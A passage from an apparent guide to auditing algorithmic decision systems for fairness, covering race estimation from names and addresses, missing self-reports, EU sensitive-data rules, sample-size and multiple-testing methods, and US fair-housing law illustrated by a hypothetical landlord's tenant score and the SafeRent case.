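In the second case, the weights apply each neighbourhood's average approval rate to both groups, which hides any difference between the groups within a neighbourhood. Weighting therefore understates the gap where the lender treats similar people differently. It would overstate the gap if group B did better than its neighbours in group A.

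As in the table's last column, Chen and colleagues found that thresholding overstated racial gaps and weighting understated them, using about 17 million real mortgage applications. They estimated race from location alone because the public records omit names. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% excluded 63% of people instead of 6.5% and made the overstatement worse.

Thresholding can also shrink a gap, because each labelled group contains members of the others. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums for Black and white voters and found a gap of $2.66 a month using self-reported race. Mixing the groups through wrong labels would by itself have cut the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with the labels was $3.42, because both the labelling errors and the premiums varied by neighbourhood. Location probably matters more in this dataset than in most real decisions, because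 the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) proposes a method for correcting the bias, called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. BIRDiE cut the error by up to 84% in estimates of party registration by race in North Carolina. But marriage can violate the assumption, and Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent gap in party support between Asian women and men.

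An auditor who has to use BISG should report both the thresholded and the weighted result. The true value may not lie between them, so a small sample with self-reported race is worth paying for as a check.

### When people do not answer

Self-reports can also be incomplete. If members of one group answer less often than others, the audit will understate the group's size but not necessarily misstate its selection rate. The problem is more serious when answering is also related to the system's output, because the selection rate can then be wrong too.

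Suppose the landlord's score recommends 45% of the smaller group and 60% of everyone else, and the company asks about race on a voluntary form.

| Who answers | Smaller group recommended | Others recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 180 of 400 (45%) | 5,760 of 9,600 (60%) | 0.75 |
| A random 50% of the smaller group and 80% of others | 90 of 200 (45%) | 4,608 of 7,680 (60%) | 0.75 |
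| In the smaller group, 80% of those recommended and 50% of the rest; 80% of others | 144 of 254 (57%) | 4,608 of 7,680 (60%) | 0.94 |

In the last row, a system that fails the four-fifths rule seems to pass it comfortably. This could easily happen if the form arrives with the decision and some people who expect unfair treatment ignore the form after a refusal. Comparing all respondents with all non-respondents would barely reveal the problem, because the smaller group is a small part of both. The recommendation rates are 59.9% for respondents and 57.5% for non-respondents.

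The company should ask everyone at the same point, before scoring them. It should explain why it is asking and keep the answers from staff who make decisions. People with weak applications may still be less willing to answer, so the auditor can use BISG on the non-respondents alone. In this example, only 36 of the 146 non-respondents in the smaller group (25%) get a recommendation. Even a rough estimate of which group each non-respondent belongs to could reveal a rate that low.

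The report should give the response rate and show how much the result could change. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) removed race and sex labels from records, sometimes at random and sometimes not, to see how an audit's recommendation changed. It argues that readers need a baseline for the audit's ordinary variation to tell whether missing labels or chance changed the result.

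### Disability and other characteristics

First names usually indicate sex, and the CFPB uses them to estimate it. But names and addresses reveal almost nothing about disability or sexual orientation.

Self-report is the main way to find out who is disabled, and the answers depend on how the question is worded. Someone with a chronic illness may answer no to "Are you disabled?" but yes to a question about difficulty walking or concentrating. Administrative records identify only some disabled people. For example, if the landlord relied on disability benefit records, it would miss disabled people who live on wages.

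An auditor can test some risks without group data. The landlord could complete its online form with a screen reader, or score pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the income comes from wages or disability benefits. These tests can reveal a fault but not how many applicants it harms.

### The privacy objection

Recording people's race, health or religion creates a file that someone could steal, or that the deployer could later use against them. People most at risk of discrimination have the most to lose from this, and they may reasonably doubt a landlord's promise that their answers will not affect their rental application.

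The usual reply to objections against collecting group data is that discrimination stays hidden if nobody holds the data. Inference is open to the same objection, since it gives people a racial label they never agreed to and cannot correct. The objection is stronger against letting decision-makers see people's answers than against the audit itself, which needs only totals by group. A trusted third party could hold the group data and return those totals. Xin and colleagues consider this often more reliable than inference.

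#### The EU's 2026 amendment

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let vendors of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to vendors and deployers of other AI systems.

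The use must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and documentation.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
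5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

Under the fourth condition, an outside auditor might have to work inside the deployer's systems or receive only totals. Article 4a does not say whether an auditor acting on the deployer's behalf counts as another party. The fifth condition makes it harder to reanalyse an old audit, so a deployer should keep the tables of counts after deleting the individual records.

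The extension permits testing but does not require it. According to the regulation's recitals, the extension is justified because detecting bias is a "substantial public interest", and vendors should be able to rely on the permission before their high-risk duties begin so that they can prepare.

Privacy and disability groups have criticised the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, lists sensitive data in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards". The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) also treats the change as a problem. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities listed it among their key concerns in January 2026. The wider permission is still justified for deployers, because a vendor's test cannot show how a system treats a particular deployer's applicants. But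 it covers far more organisations than before, and many of them have little experience of protecting such data.

### Releasing audit data without exposing people

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, who proved that an auditor testing the wrong population can reach the wrong result, propose a way to give auditors data on the right one:

1. The auditor tells the company which protected group to include and how many records to supply.
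2. The company runs its model on its own data.
3. It either sets up a procedure to randomise these records or trains a generator of synthetic ones.
4. It produces the number of records the auditor asked for.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gap between groups without querying the model.

Both versions use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what the company releases. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

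The randomised version keeps each true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with another. For a yes-or-no field and an ε of about 1.1, it keeps 75% of values and flips 25%. If 40% of the released values are "yes", the true share is about (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30%, but nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true.

This works poorly for small groups. If the landlord randomised only the group label in this way, 2,700 of its 10,000 records would carry the smaller group's label, and 300 of those labels would be correct. The auditor's estimate of how many of the smaller group's members the score recommended would centre on the true 180, with a standard error of about 67.

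To make the synthetic version, the company adds noise to selected tables of counts and generates new records that fit them. It preserves the joint counts of group, outcome and prediction, which the fairness measures need. An auditor who later wants to study another group, or the overlap of two groups, cannot assume that the synthetic records are accurate for it.

In tests on two census datasets, both versions generally estimated gaps between groups better than an auditor who queried the model with randomly invented people, which is a weak baseline. The main tests also used weak privacy protection, with ε set at 10, which would flip only about one yes-or-no value in 22,000. The estimates became less accurate with stronger privacy.

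The scheme protects data when the company releases them, but the company must first hold the group labels. The company also prepares the records, so the auditor has to trust it not to leave out inconvenient ones. An independent body could reduce that risk by checking a random sample of the original records on the company's premises.

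## Choosing the sample and handling small groups

The landlord company scores 10,000 applicants a year, but only about 400 belong to the smaller racial group, and a typical building gets 20. Even if every group label is right, an audit of 20 people can easily miss a large gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible reasons for a clean audit: the system has no disparity, the auditor looked in the wrong place, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in all three cases, so an auditor should calculate in advance how large a gap must be for the data to reveal it.

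### Significance, power and the smallest gap worth detecting

The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when the groups' true rates are equal, and auditors usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, and the usual target is 80%. The auditor must also choose the smallest gap worth detecting, and should base that choice on the harm a gap would do, regardless of what data are available.

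Suppose the landlord's score recommends 60% of other applicants and 50% of the smaller group. This 10-percentage-point gap is worth detecting because a 12-point gap would lower the impact ratio to 0.8. The table shows what an audit can detect with one year of data.

| Unit | Smaller group | Others | 95% interval for the gap | Chance of detecting a 10-point gap | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
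| One building | 20 | 480 | −12 to 32 points | 14% | About 30 points |
| One region | 80 | 1,920 | −1 to 21 points | 42% | About 16 points |
| Whole company | 400 | 9,600 | 5 to 15 points | 98% | About 7 points |

In one building the interval extends about 22 points either way, so the data are compatible with a severe disadvantage for the smaller group and with a clear advantage. (The figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for a group of 20.)

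The company's log covers everyone it scored, so last year's gap in selection rates is exact. The interval is used to judge whether a system that treats the two groups alike could have produced this gap because of who happened to apply that year. Sampling error also matters when each record costs money to check, for example because someone has to phone applicants or read their files.

Some groups are so small that no result, or only an extreme one, would be significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate these limits. If a system refuses 40% of people overall, as the landlord's roughly does, the difference for a group of 10 is significant only if the system refuses at least eight of them. If it refuses 90% overall, even refusing everyone in a group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members.

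Which gaps are significant therefore depends partly on which groups are large. Roy and colleagues ran audits on simulated patients, covering 16 diseases and 15 characteristics, such as insurance and income. They counted the diseases in which each characteristic produced a significant gap. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the characteristic's gap, which rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could detect.

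### The sample-size formula

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of people an audit needs when it compares two groups, A and B:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_A² / p + σ_B² / (1 − p)) / (τ − t)²

Here p is the share of the sample taken from group A, τ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and t is the gap the auditor will tolerate, which may be zero. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution, with z₁ = 1.96 for 5% significance and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. The variance σ² depends on the measure. For a selection rate s, it is s(1 − s).

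The total is smallest when the auditor samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation σ, a rule known as Neyman allocation:

p = σ_A / (σ_A + σ_B)

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × (σ_A + σ_B) / (τ − t))²

For the landlord's rates of 60% and 50%, with no tolerance, the calculation has three steps:

1. The standard deviations are √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, which add up to 0.99.
2. Multiplying by 1.96 + 0.84 gives about 2.77.
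3. Dividing by the gap of 0.10 and squaring gives about 770 people.

The best split is nearly equal, with about 389 people from the smaller group and 381 others. The split would be less equal if the rates were further apart. For example, with rates of 90% and 50%, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so five-eighths of the sample should come from the group with the 50% rate.

If the auditor instead samples applicants at random, about 4% of the sample will belong to the smaller group, and the first formula gives a sample size of about 5,100. The auditor would have to process nearly 4,900 other applicants to find about 204 from the smaller group.

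The formula requires estimates of the rates before the audit has measured them. Singh and colleagues suggest taking these estimates from training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. They also use 1.96 for z₁, even though their test is for a gap in one direction only. An auditor who accepts a one-sided 5% test can use 1.64, which reduces the landlord's sample to about 610.

#### Tolerances are expensive to test

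Showing that a gap exceeds a tolerance takes far more data than showing that it isn't zero. Suppose the smaller group's true rate is 45%, a gap of 15 points. About 340 people are enough to detect the gap. If the auditor tolerates 12 points, the formula requires about 8,500 people, half of them from the smaller group. The landlord would need more than ten years of applications to find that many.

An auditor can still report how large a gap the data support. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) recommend a lower confidence bound, the smallest gap reasonably compatible with the data. For the whole company, the measured gap is 10 points and the lower bound is about 6. The audit has therefore found a gap but not established that it exceeds 12 points.

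Tang and colleagues use this bound for formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful. For early warnings, they propose more sensitive tests, which raise more false alarms when the true gap is close to the tolerance. A landlord checking its own system every quarter could reasonably accept those false alarms, since each one only requires a closer look at the files.

#### Error rates need more people

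An auditor can measure a true positive rate only on people who have the outcome. Its variance is therefore larger:

σ² = TPR × (1 − TPR) / (share of the group with the outcome)

Suppose a hospital's system finds 60% of the people with a disease in one group and 50% in another, and 10% of each group has the disease. The audit needs about 770 people with the disease to detect that gap, so the auditor divides 770 by 0.10 and samples about 7,700 patients. The same gap in selection rates would require only about 770 patients in total, because every patient counts toward a selection rate. For a false positive rate, the auditor divides by the share of patients without the disease instead.

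Singh and colleagues give a real example, a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Detecting its 9-point gap in selection rates between white and Black people would take 855 people, and detecting its 11-point gap in true positive rates would take 1,379. Their printed formula for positive predictive value uses the true positive rate where it apparently should use the predictive value itself, so auditors should correct it before relying on it.

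The formulas also assume that each record comes from a different person. Ten scans of one patient provide much less information than one scan from each of ten patients, so the auditor should count people rather than records.

### Oversampling and pooling

Oversampling means giving a small group a larger share of the sample than it has of the population. The 770-person sample does this, since half of it comes from a group that makes up 4% of applicants. To calculate figures for the whole population, auditors then need to weight each group's result by its share of applicants. The unweighted recommendation rate in that sample would be about 55%, but the company's overall rate is 0.96 × 60% + 0.04 × 50%, or 59.6%.

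To oversample a group, the auditor has to know who is likely to belong to it. If the company has no self-reports, the auditor could use surnames and addresses to choose whom to contact, then ask those people which group they belong to. The sample would miss people whose names and addresses are not typical of their group unless the auditor also chose some contacts at random.

Oversampling cannot help if the group has too few members. The landlord has only 20 applicants from the smaller group in one building, so the auditor can only add applicants from other years or other buildings. If the rates stay the same, a test with 80% power needs about 204 applicants from that group. The whole company gets that many in about six months, a region in two and a half years and a single building in ten years.

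A ten-year pool would mix several versions of the system and probably several cut-offs, so the auditor should pool only records from the same version, cut-off and type of decision. Pooling records from different buildings can also hide a gap or create one, as the earlier two-site examples showed. Calculating the gap within each building and then averaging the results prevents differences between buildings from creating a false gap. Opposite gaps can still cancel out in the average, so the report should also show how much the gap varies between buildings.

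### Sharing information across groups

Hierarchical models are a compromise between testing each small group alone and pooling them all. They move each group's estimate towards an average, and they move small groups the most. In a simple version, known as empirical Bayes:

estimate = average + v / (v + e) × (measured rate − average)

Here v is the variance of the true rates between groups, and e is the variance due to chance in one group's measured rate.

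Suppose the landlord's buildings offer homes to 50% of the smaller group's applicants on average, and the true rates vary between buildings with a standard deviation of 5 points. One building makes offers to six of its 20 applicants from the group, or 30%. The variance between buildings, v, is then 0.0025 and the sampling variance, e, is about 0.0125, so the estimate moves five-sixths of the way to the average and becomes 47%. If the building had 400 such applicants and the same 30% rate, the estimate would be 34%.

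This improves accuracy on average, because most extreme results in tiny groups are due to chance. But it can hide the case an auditor most wants to find. If the manager of that building really is turning the group away, the model's estimated rate will still be almost normal. The auditor should publish the raw count next to the estimate and read the 14 refused applications.

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) was an early proposal to use such models in audits. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison of methods in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They used the records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals and a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. A sample of 5,000 patients included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations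 of race, sex and age had fewer than 25 patients.

The method fits a regression to the groups' measured rates, using race, age and sex, individually and in every combination, along with medical factors such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty shrinks any effect that the data do not support. With no penalty, every group keeps its measured rate, while a very large penalty gives every group the same rate. Cross-validation chooses a penalty between these extremes by repeatedly testing the fit on held-out records.

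For small groups, the regression and empirical Bayes were both much more accurate than separate estimates. A rival Bayesian method produced narrow confidence intervals that missed the true value too often. The regression's intervals were reliable but at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, about the same gain as having 1.6 times as many people. A 20% reduction would narrow the landlord's interval for one building from 22 points either way to about 18. Sharing information across groups is therefore worthwhile, but 20 applicants are still too few for a verdict.

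### Reporting the interval without a verdict

If the interval is wide, a pass or fail verdict depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares an "optimist", who considers a system fair until the data prove otherwise, with a "pessimist", who considers it unfair until the data prove it fair. Given the same data on the 20 applicants to the landlord's building, the optimist would pass the system and the pessimist would fail it.

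The choice also affects incentives. Under the optimist's rule, a deployer with little data about a minority is likely to pass the audit, so it has a reason not to collect more. The pessimist's rule gives deployers a reason to collect data, but it would fail nearly every system on its smallest groups, however fair the system is.

Himmelreich and colleagues object more strongly to measures that multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, such as the one Kearns and colleagues proposed earlier. Such a measure would count a 10-point gap for the landlord's smaller group as 0.4 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, a system could never fail because of its error rate on a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. The objection is convincing because having little evidence about a group makes its results uncertain but doesn't justify a lower standard.

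*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the whole company, with an interval of 5 to 15 points, the score would be 5 points. For one building, it would be zero because the interval includes zero. A score of zero means only that the data do not establish a gap, not that the system treats the groups equally. An auditor should therefore report such a result as unresolved, along with the group's counts, the interval, the smallest detectable gap and any evidence about how the system reaches its decisions.

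For one building, the landlord's report might state that the score recommended 10 of 20 applicants in the smaller group and 288 of 480 others. It would give the interval for the gap between the two rates, −12 to 32 points, note that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points, and mark the result as unresolved. The auditor could then check the 20 files for errors, or submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail. This approach is more informative than leaving out small categories, which New York's rule allows.

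The usual formula for a confidence interval can fail badly in very small groups. If a system recommends all five members of a group, the formula gives a rate of 100% with no uncertainty. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian calculation when any of the four counts (selected and not selected in each of the two groups) is below 30. This calculation first treats every rate as equally likely, then updates on the data. For five recommendations out of five, it gives a 95% interval from 54% to almost 100%.

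Verdicts near a threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to the people tested. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the threshold changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. The comparison was post hoc, and many verdicts used the same records, so the exact proportions mean little. The result is still a good reason to withhold a verdict when the interval includes the threshold.

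### Reweighting test data to match the people served

A vendor's file may contain plenty of people but in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects this by counting some records more than others. For a person in group g with characteristics x:

weight = share of group g with x among the people served / share of group g with x in the audit data

In the earlier income-band example, half of each group in the vendor's file had high incomes, compared with 75% of group A and 25% of group B in the county. The calculation below uses 100 records from each group.

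| | Records | Approved | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 50 | 40 | 1.5 | 75 | 60 |
| Group A, low income | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| Group B, high income | 50 | 40 | 0.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Group B, low income | 50 | 20 | 1.5 | 75 | 30 |

The weighted selection rates are 70% for group A and 50% for group B, which recovers the county's true impact ratio of 0.71.

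Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the 100 records in each group have an effective sample size of about 80. If only five of group B's 100 records were for people with low incomes, compared with 95% of group B in the county, each of the five would have a weight of 19, and the group's effective sample size would be only five or six.

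Reweighting fails completely if the audit data include nobody like some of the people served. No weight can make a file without voucher holders represent the landlord's 1,500 applicants with vouchers. Serious problems can also arise when the data include a few such people. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) warns that the conditions for reweighting fail even under apparently mild shifts, such as between two bell curves with the same spread and slightly different averages. The weights grow without limit in the tails of those curves. Auditors often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the vendor's population.

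This problem is especially likely to affect minorities. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes an asymmetric shift, in which one group's characteristics differ between populations and the other's do not. This happens when the original data cover the full range of one group but only part of the range of the other. The auditor then has to give the largest weights to the few records from the group with less coverage.

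Reweighting gives correct selection rates only if the weights account for every input that affects the system's output. For error rates, the relation between characteristics and outcomes must also be the same in both populations. Reweighting by income therefore cannot reveal a change in that relation (concept shift), such as the one caused by the closure of a county's main employer.

When that relation holds, an auditor can estimate local error rates without any local outcomes. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) shows how to do this by reweighting records with known outcomes to match an unlabelled dataset from the target population. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion if the auditor can find a set of characteristics that accounts for the relevant differences between the populations. An auditor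 can't test either condition without some local outcomes, so a deployer should track outcomes for at least a small local sample.

### Intersectional groups and multiple tests

An intersectional group, such as older Black women, combines two or more characteristics. Testing each characteristic separately can miss harm to such a group, and would have missed it for many Black women in the pymetrics data. But the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

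If the landlord divides its applicants by five racial groups, two sexes, three age bands and whether they have a voucher, it has 60 subgroups. The 400 people in the smaller racial group would fall into 12 of them, an average of 33 each. If 15% of the 400 have vouchers, the six subgroups of voucher holders would average 10 people each.

The auditor should choose a short list of combinations in advance, using the law, earlier complaints and interviews with the people affected. The company could examine the other combinations for warning signs without claiming to have tested them properly.

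An audit can also check whether a combined group, such as Black women, faces an extra disadvantage. Suppose a system selects 60% of white men, 55% of white women and 50% of Black men. If the two gaps add up, it should select 45% of Black women, so a rate of 35% would mean an extra gap of 10 points. Detecting an extra gap takes about four times as many people as detecting an ordinary gap of the same size, even if all four groups are equally large.

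Herlihy and colleagues applied similar tests to the diabetes data. They found that race, sex and age helped explain differences in selection rates and false positive rates, even after accounting for medical factors. They detected no differences in false negative rates, but the intervals were so wide that they attributed this to the small sample rather than to the model missing patients equally often in every group.

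#### Correcting for the number of tests

Testing 60 groups at a 5% significance level would produce about three false alarms even if the system were fair. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 60 tests, this more than doubles the sample needed to detect a given gap.

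The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that the auditor flagged by mistake. For m tests and a limit of q:

1. Rank the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal.)
2. Give the test at rank k a threshold of q × k / m.
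3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that group and every group ranked above it in the list.

Suppose an auditor tests ten groups with a limit of 5%, and the four largest p-values are all above 0.10.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
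| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |

The auditor flags four groups, including the one at rank 3, because rank 4 meets its threshold. The auditor would flag six groups without a correction and only two with Bonferroni.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, used false discovery control to audit COMPAS, a US system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They tested 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, using records of 6,781 people. A false positive was someone labelled high-risk who did not reoffend. The audit flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of wrongly flagged groups to 10%.

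They set a stricter standard for declaring that a system performs adequately, requiring that all the bounds in the audit hold at once with high probability. They argue that falsely certifying a system as fair does more harm than a false alarm. That is sensible for a published certificate, since an applicant is unlikely to discover the mistake.

Overlapping groups complicate the correction because the same people are counted in more than one test, so the results for women and for Black women, for example, are not independent. Tang and colleagues prove that their test works with Benjamini-Hochberg for groups that do not overlap. An auditor can rely on that result for the 60 separate combinations but not for a list that also includes all women. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same correction to identify which groups a system disadvantages.

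The auditor must also decide which tests to count together when correcting for multiple comparisons. In the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues, this correction removed most findings of adverse impact on Hispanic applicants. They note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator may investigate selected employers. One employer's result shouldn't become less serious because its vendor has hundreds of other clients, but a correction across all clients makes sense when someone searches the whole list for problems.

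### Synthetic test records

Some researchers propose adding artificial records to small groups. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to produce chest scans for a given sex, age band and COVID-19 status. They audited a COVID-19 classifier with 71,037 synthetic images and, separately, with a small real test set of 16,761 images from 187 patients. They used a large real test set of 71,037 images as the reference.

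Classifier performance across seven groups followed the same order on the synthetic images as on the reference, a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the small real set. The next table gives the average error in each group's Matthews correlation coefficient, a performance score that summarises all four counts in a confusion matrix and has a maximum of 1.

| Real images of the group in the small test set | Error with synthetic images | Error with the small real set |
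|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Synthetic images were therefore better for small groups and worse for large ones. An auditor without a large reference set would not know the group size at which synthetic images stop being better, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that this size depends on the generator.

The test was also easier than a real audit. The generator was trained on 62,829 real images, and most of the reference set came from the same images. A hospital with only a small test set would have no such collection for training. The generator also controlled age poorly. A separate classifier put the generated images in the intended one of five age bands only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The results come from one generator and one dataset, so they do not establish that the method works elsewhere.

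For tabular data, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) builds test records by combining datasets that share a variable. A bank might hold occupation and loan details but not race, while a public survey holds occupation and race. The paper reports that fairness measures from its synthetic records were close to those from real data. But joining files this way generally requires an assumption about how race relates to the loan details within each occupation. Assuming no relationship will hide any racial difference in loan details among people with the same job, much as BISG weights can.

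Artificial records add no new observations of the people the system serves. They can help an auditor decide which groups to sample next, but the auditor still needs data from real members of a small group to support a finding about it.

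## Auditing housing systems

By the time an applicant can prove that a landlord wrongly refused them, the landlord has usually let the home to someone else. The applicant may have to pay more for somewhere worse, or may have nowhere to go. An audit of a housing system therefore has to count delays and temporary refusals as well as final decisions.

Landlords often share vendors, which increases the harm. If five landlords each refuse 40% of applicants independently, about 1% of people who apply to all five are refused every time. If all five use the same score and cut-off, 40% are. As in the pymetrics study, a landlord that audited only its own decisions would not see the difference.

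Tenant screening reports draw on credit, court and criminal records, which can be out of date or belong to someone with the same name. An error in a vendor's database appears in the report of every landlord who buys one on that applicant from the vendor. Neighbourhoods also differ so much in race, income and house prices that a system can work well for a city overall but badly in one part of it.

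Audits of housing systems should test for bias on more than race. Disability was the basis for 54.6% of the more than 32,000 US housing discrimination complaints in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). Complaints do not measure how common discrimination is, but an audit that ignores disability omits the most common basis for complaints.

### What the Fair Housing Act covers

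The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status (having children in the household). It does not list source of income, so federal law protects housing voucher holders only indirectly, when a rule against them disproportionately harms a protected group. Massachusetts and some other states ban discrimination against voucher holders directly.

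In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also set a "robust causality requirement," under which a plaintiff must identify a policy that caused the racial disparity, not just show that the disparity exists.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a test for these claims into a rule in 2013. A 2020 version would have made them harder to prove, but a court suspended it before it took effect. HUD reinstated the original test in 2023. The test has much the same three steps as a Title VII claim, with a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" in place of business necessity.

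In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the rule and leave the test to the courts. It cited Executive Order 14281 and a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes. The removal was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) reopened it for comment for 60 days in a supplemental notice. In the same notice, HUD also proposed to remove disparate impact from its separate rules for organisations that receive its funding.

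Removing HUD's rule would not abolish disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the Act itself. But *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would have to decide when a claim can succeed without HUD's codified test. HUD has also decided to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (National Apartment Association, 2026). Landlords can therefore expect less federal enforcement, but tenants and states can still sue. Since courts may apply different tests, the safest audit collects evidence on the gap in outcomes between groups, the justification for the policy, and the alternatives to it.

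### The SafeRent score

*Louis v. SafeRent*, a class action in Massachusetts, raised the question of whether a score designed for tenants in general was fair to tenants with vouchers. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with vouchers, sued SafeRent Solutions in 2022 after landlords turned them down because of its score. Louis also sued Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the building she had applied to.

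The judge, Angel Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, summarised the complaint's account of how the score worked:

1. SafeRent gathered an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and eviction history.
2. Its algorithm weighted these factors by how well they predicted "lease performance" and produced a score from 200 to 800.
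3. The landlord chose a minimum score, and could add a range for conditional acceptance.
4. SafeRent told the landlord to accept, decline or accept with conditions.

Landlords could not change the algorithm or see its weights, so they chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores. The algorithm did not consider vouchers.

#### Why leaving out the voucher matters

Public housing authorities pay on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein. Vouchers covered about 69% of Louis's rent and 57% of Douglas's. The Justice Department, which filed a statement on the law in the case, called vouchers a "highly-relevant factor" because they make tenants more likely to pay.

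A voucher reduces the landlord's risk in two ways. The tenant has a smaller bill to pay, and can ask for an exemption from the minimum rent after losing a job or suffering another hardship. The landlord also loses less if the tenant stops paying. A tenant who owes 27% of the rent would have to be about 3.7 times as likely to miss payments as an unsubsidised tenant before the landlord could expect to lose as much rent. (This leaves out damage and legal costs, which a voucher may not reduce.)

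The same credit history can therefore imply a different risk for voucher holders, which is a concept shift. The invented figures below show how a score could predict well within each group and still treat voucher holders unfairly.

| Score | Other tenants who miss rent | Voucher holders who miss rent |
|---|---|---|
| 500–549 | 20% | 8% |
| 550–599 | 14% | 6% |
| 600–649 | 8% | 4% |

Tenants with higher scores pay more reliably in both groups, so the vendor could truthfully report that its score works for voucher holders. But a landlord that sets the minimum at 600 because it accepts a risk of up to 8% would refuse voucher holders with scores of 500 to 599, whose risk is also within that limit. An auditor would find this by checking calibration separately for voucher holders.

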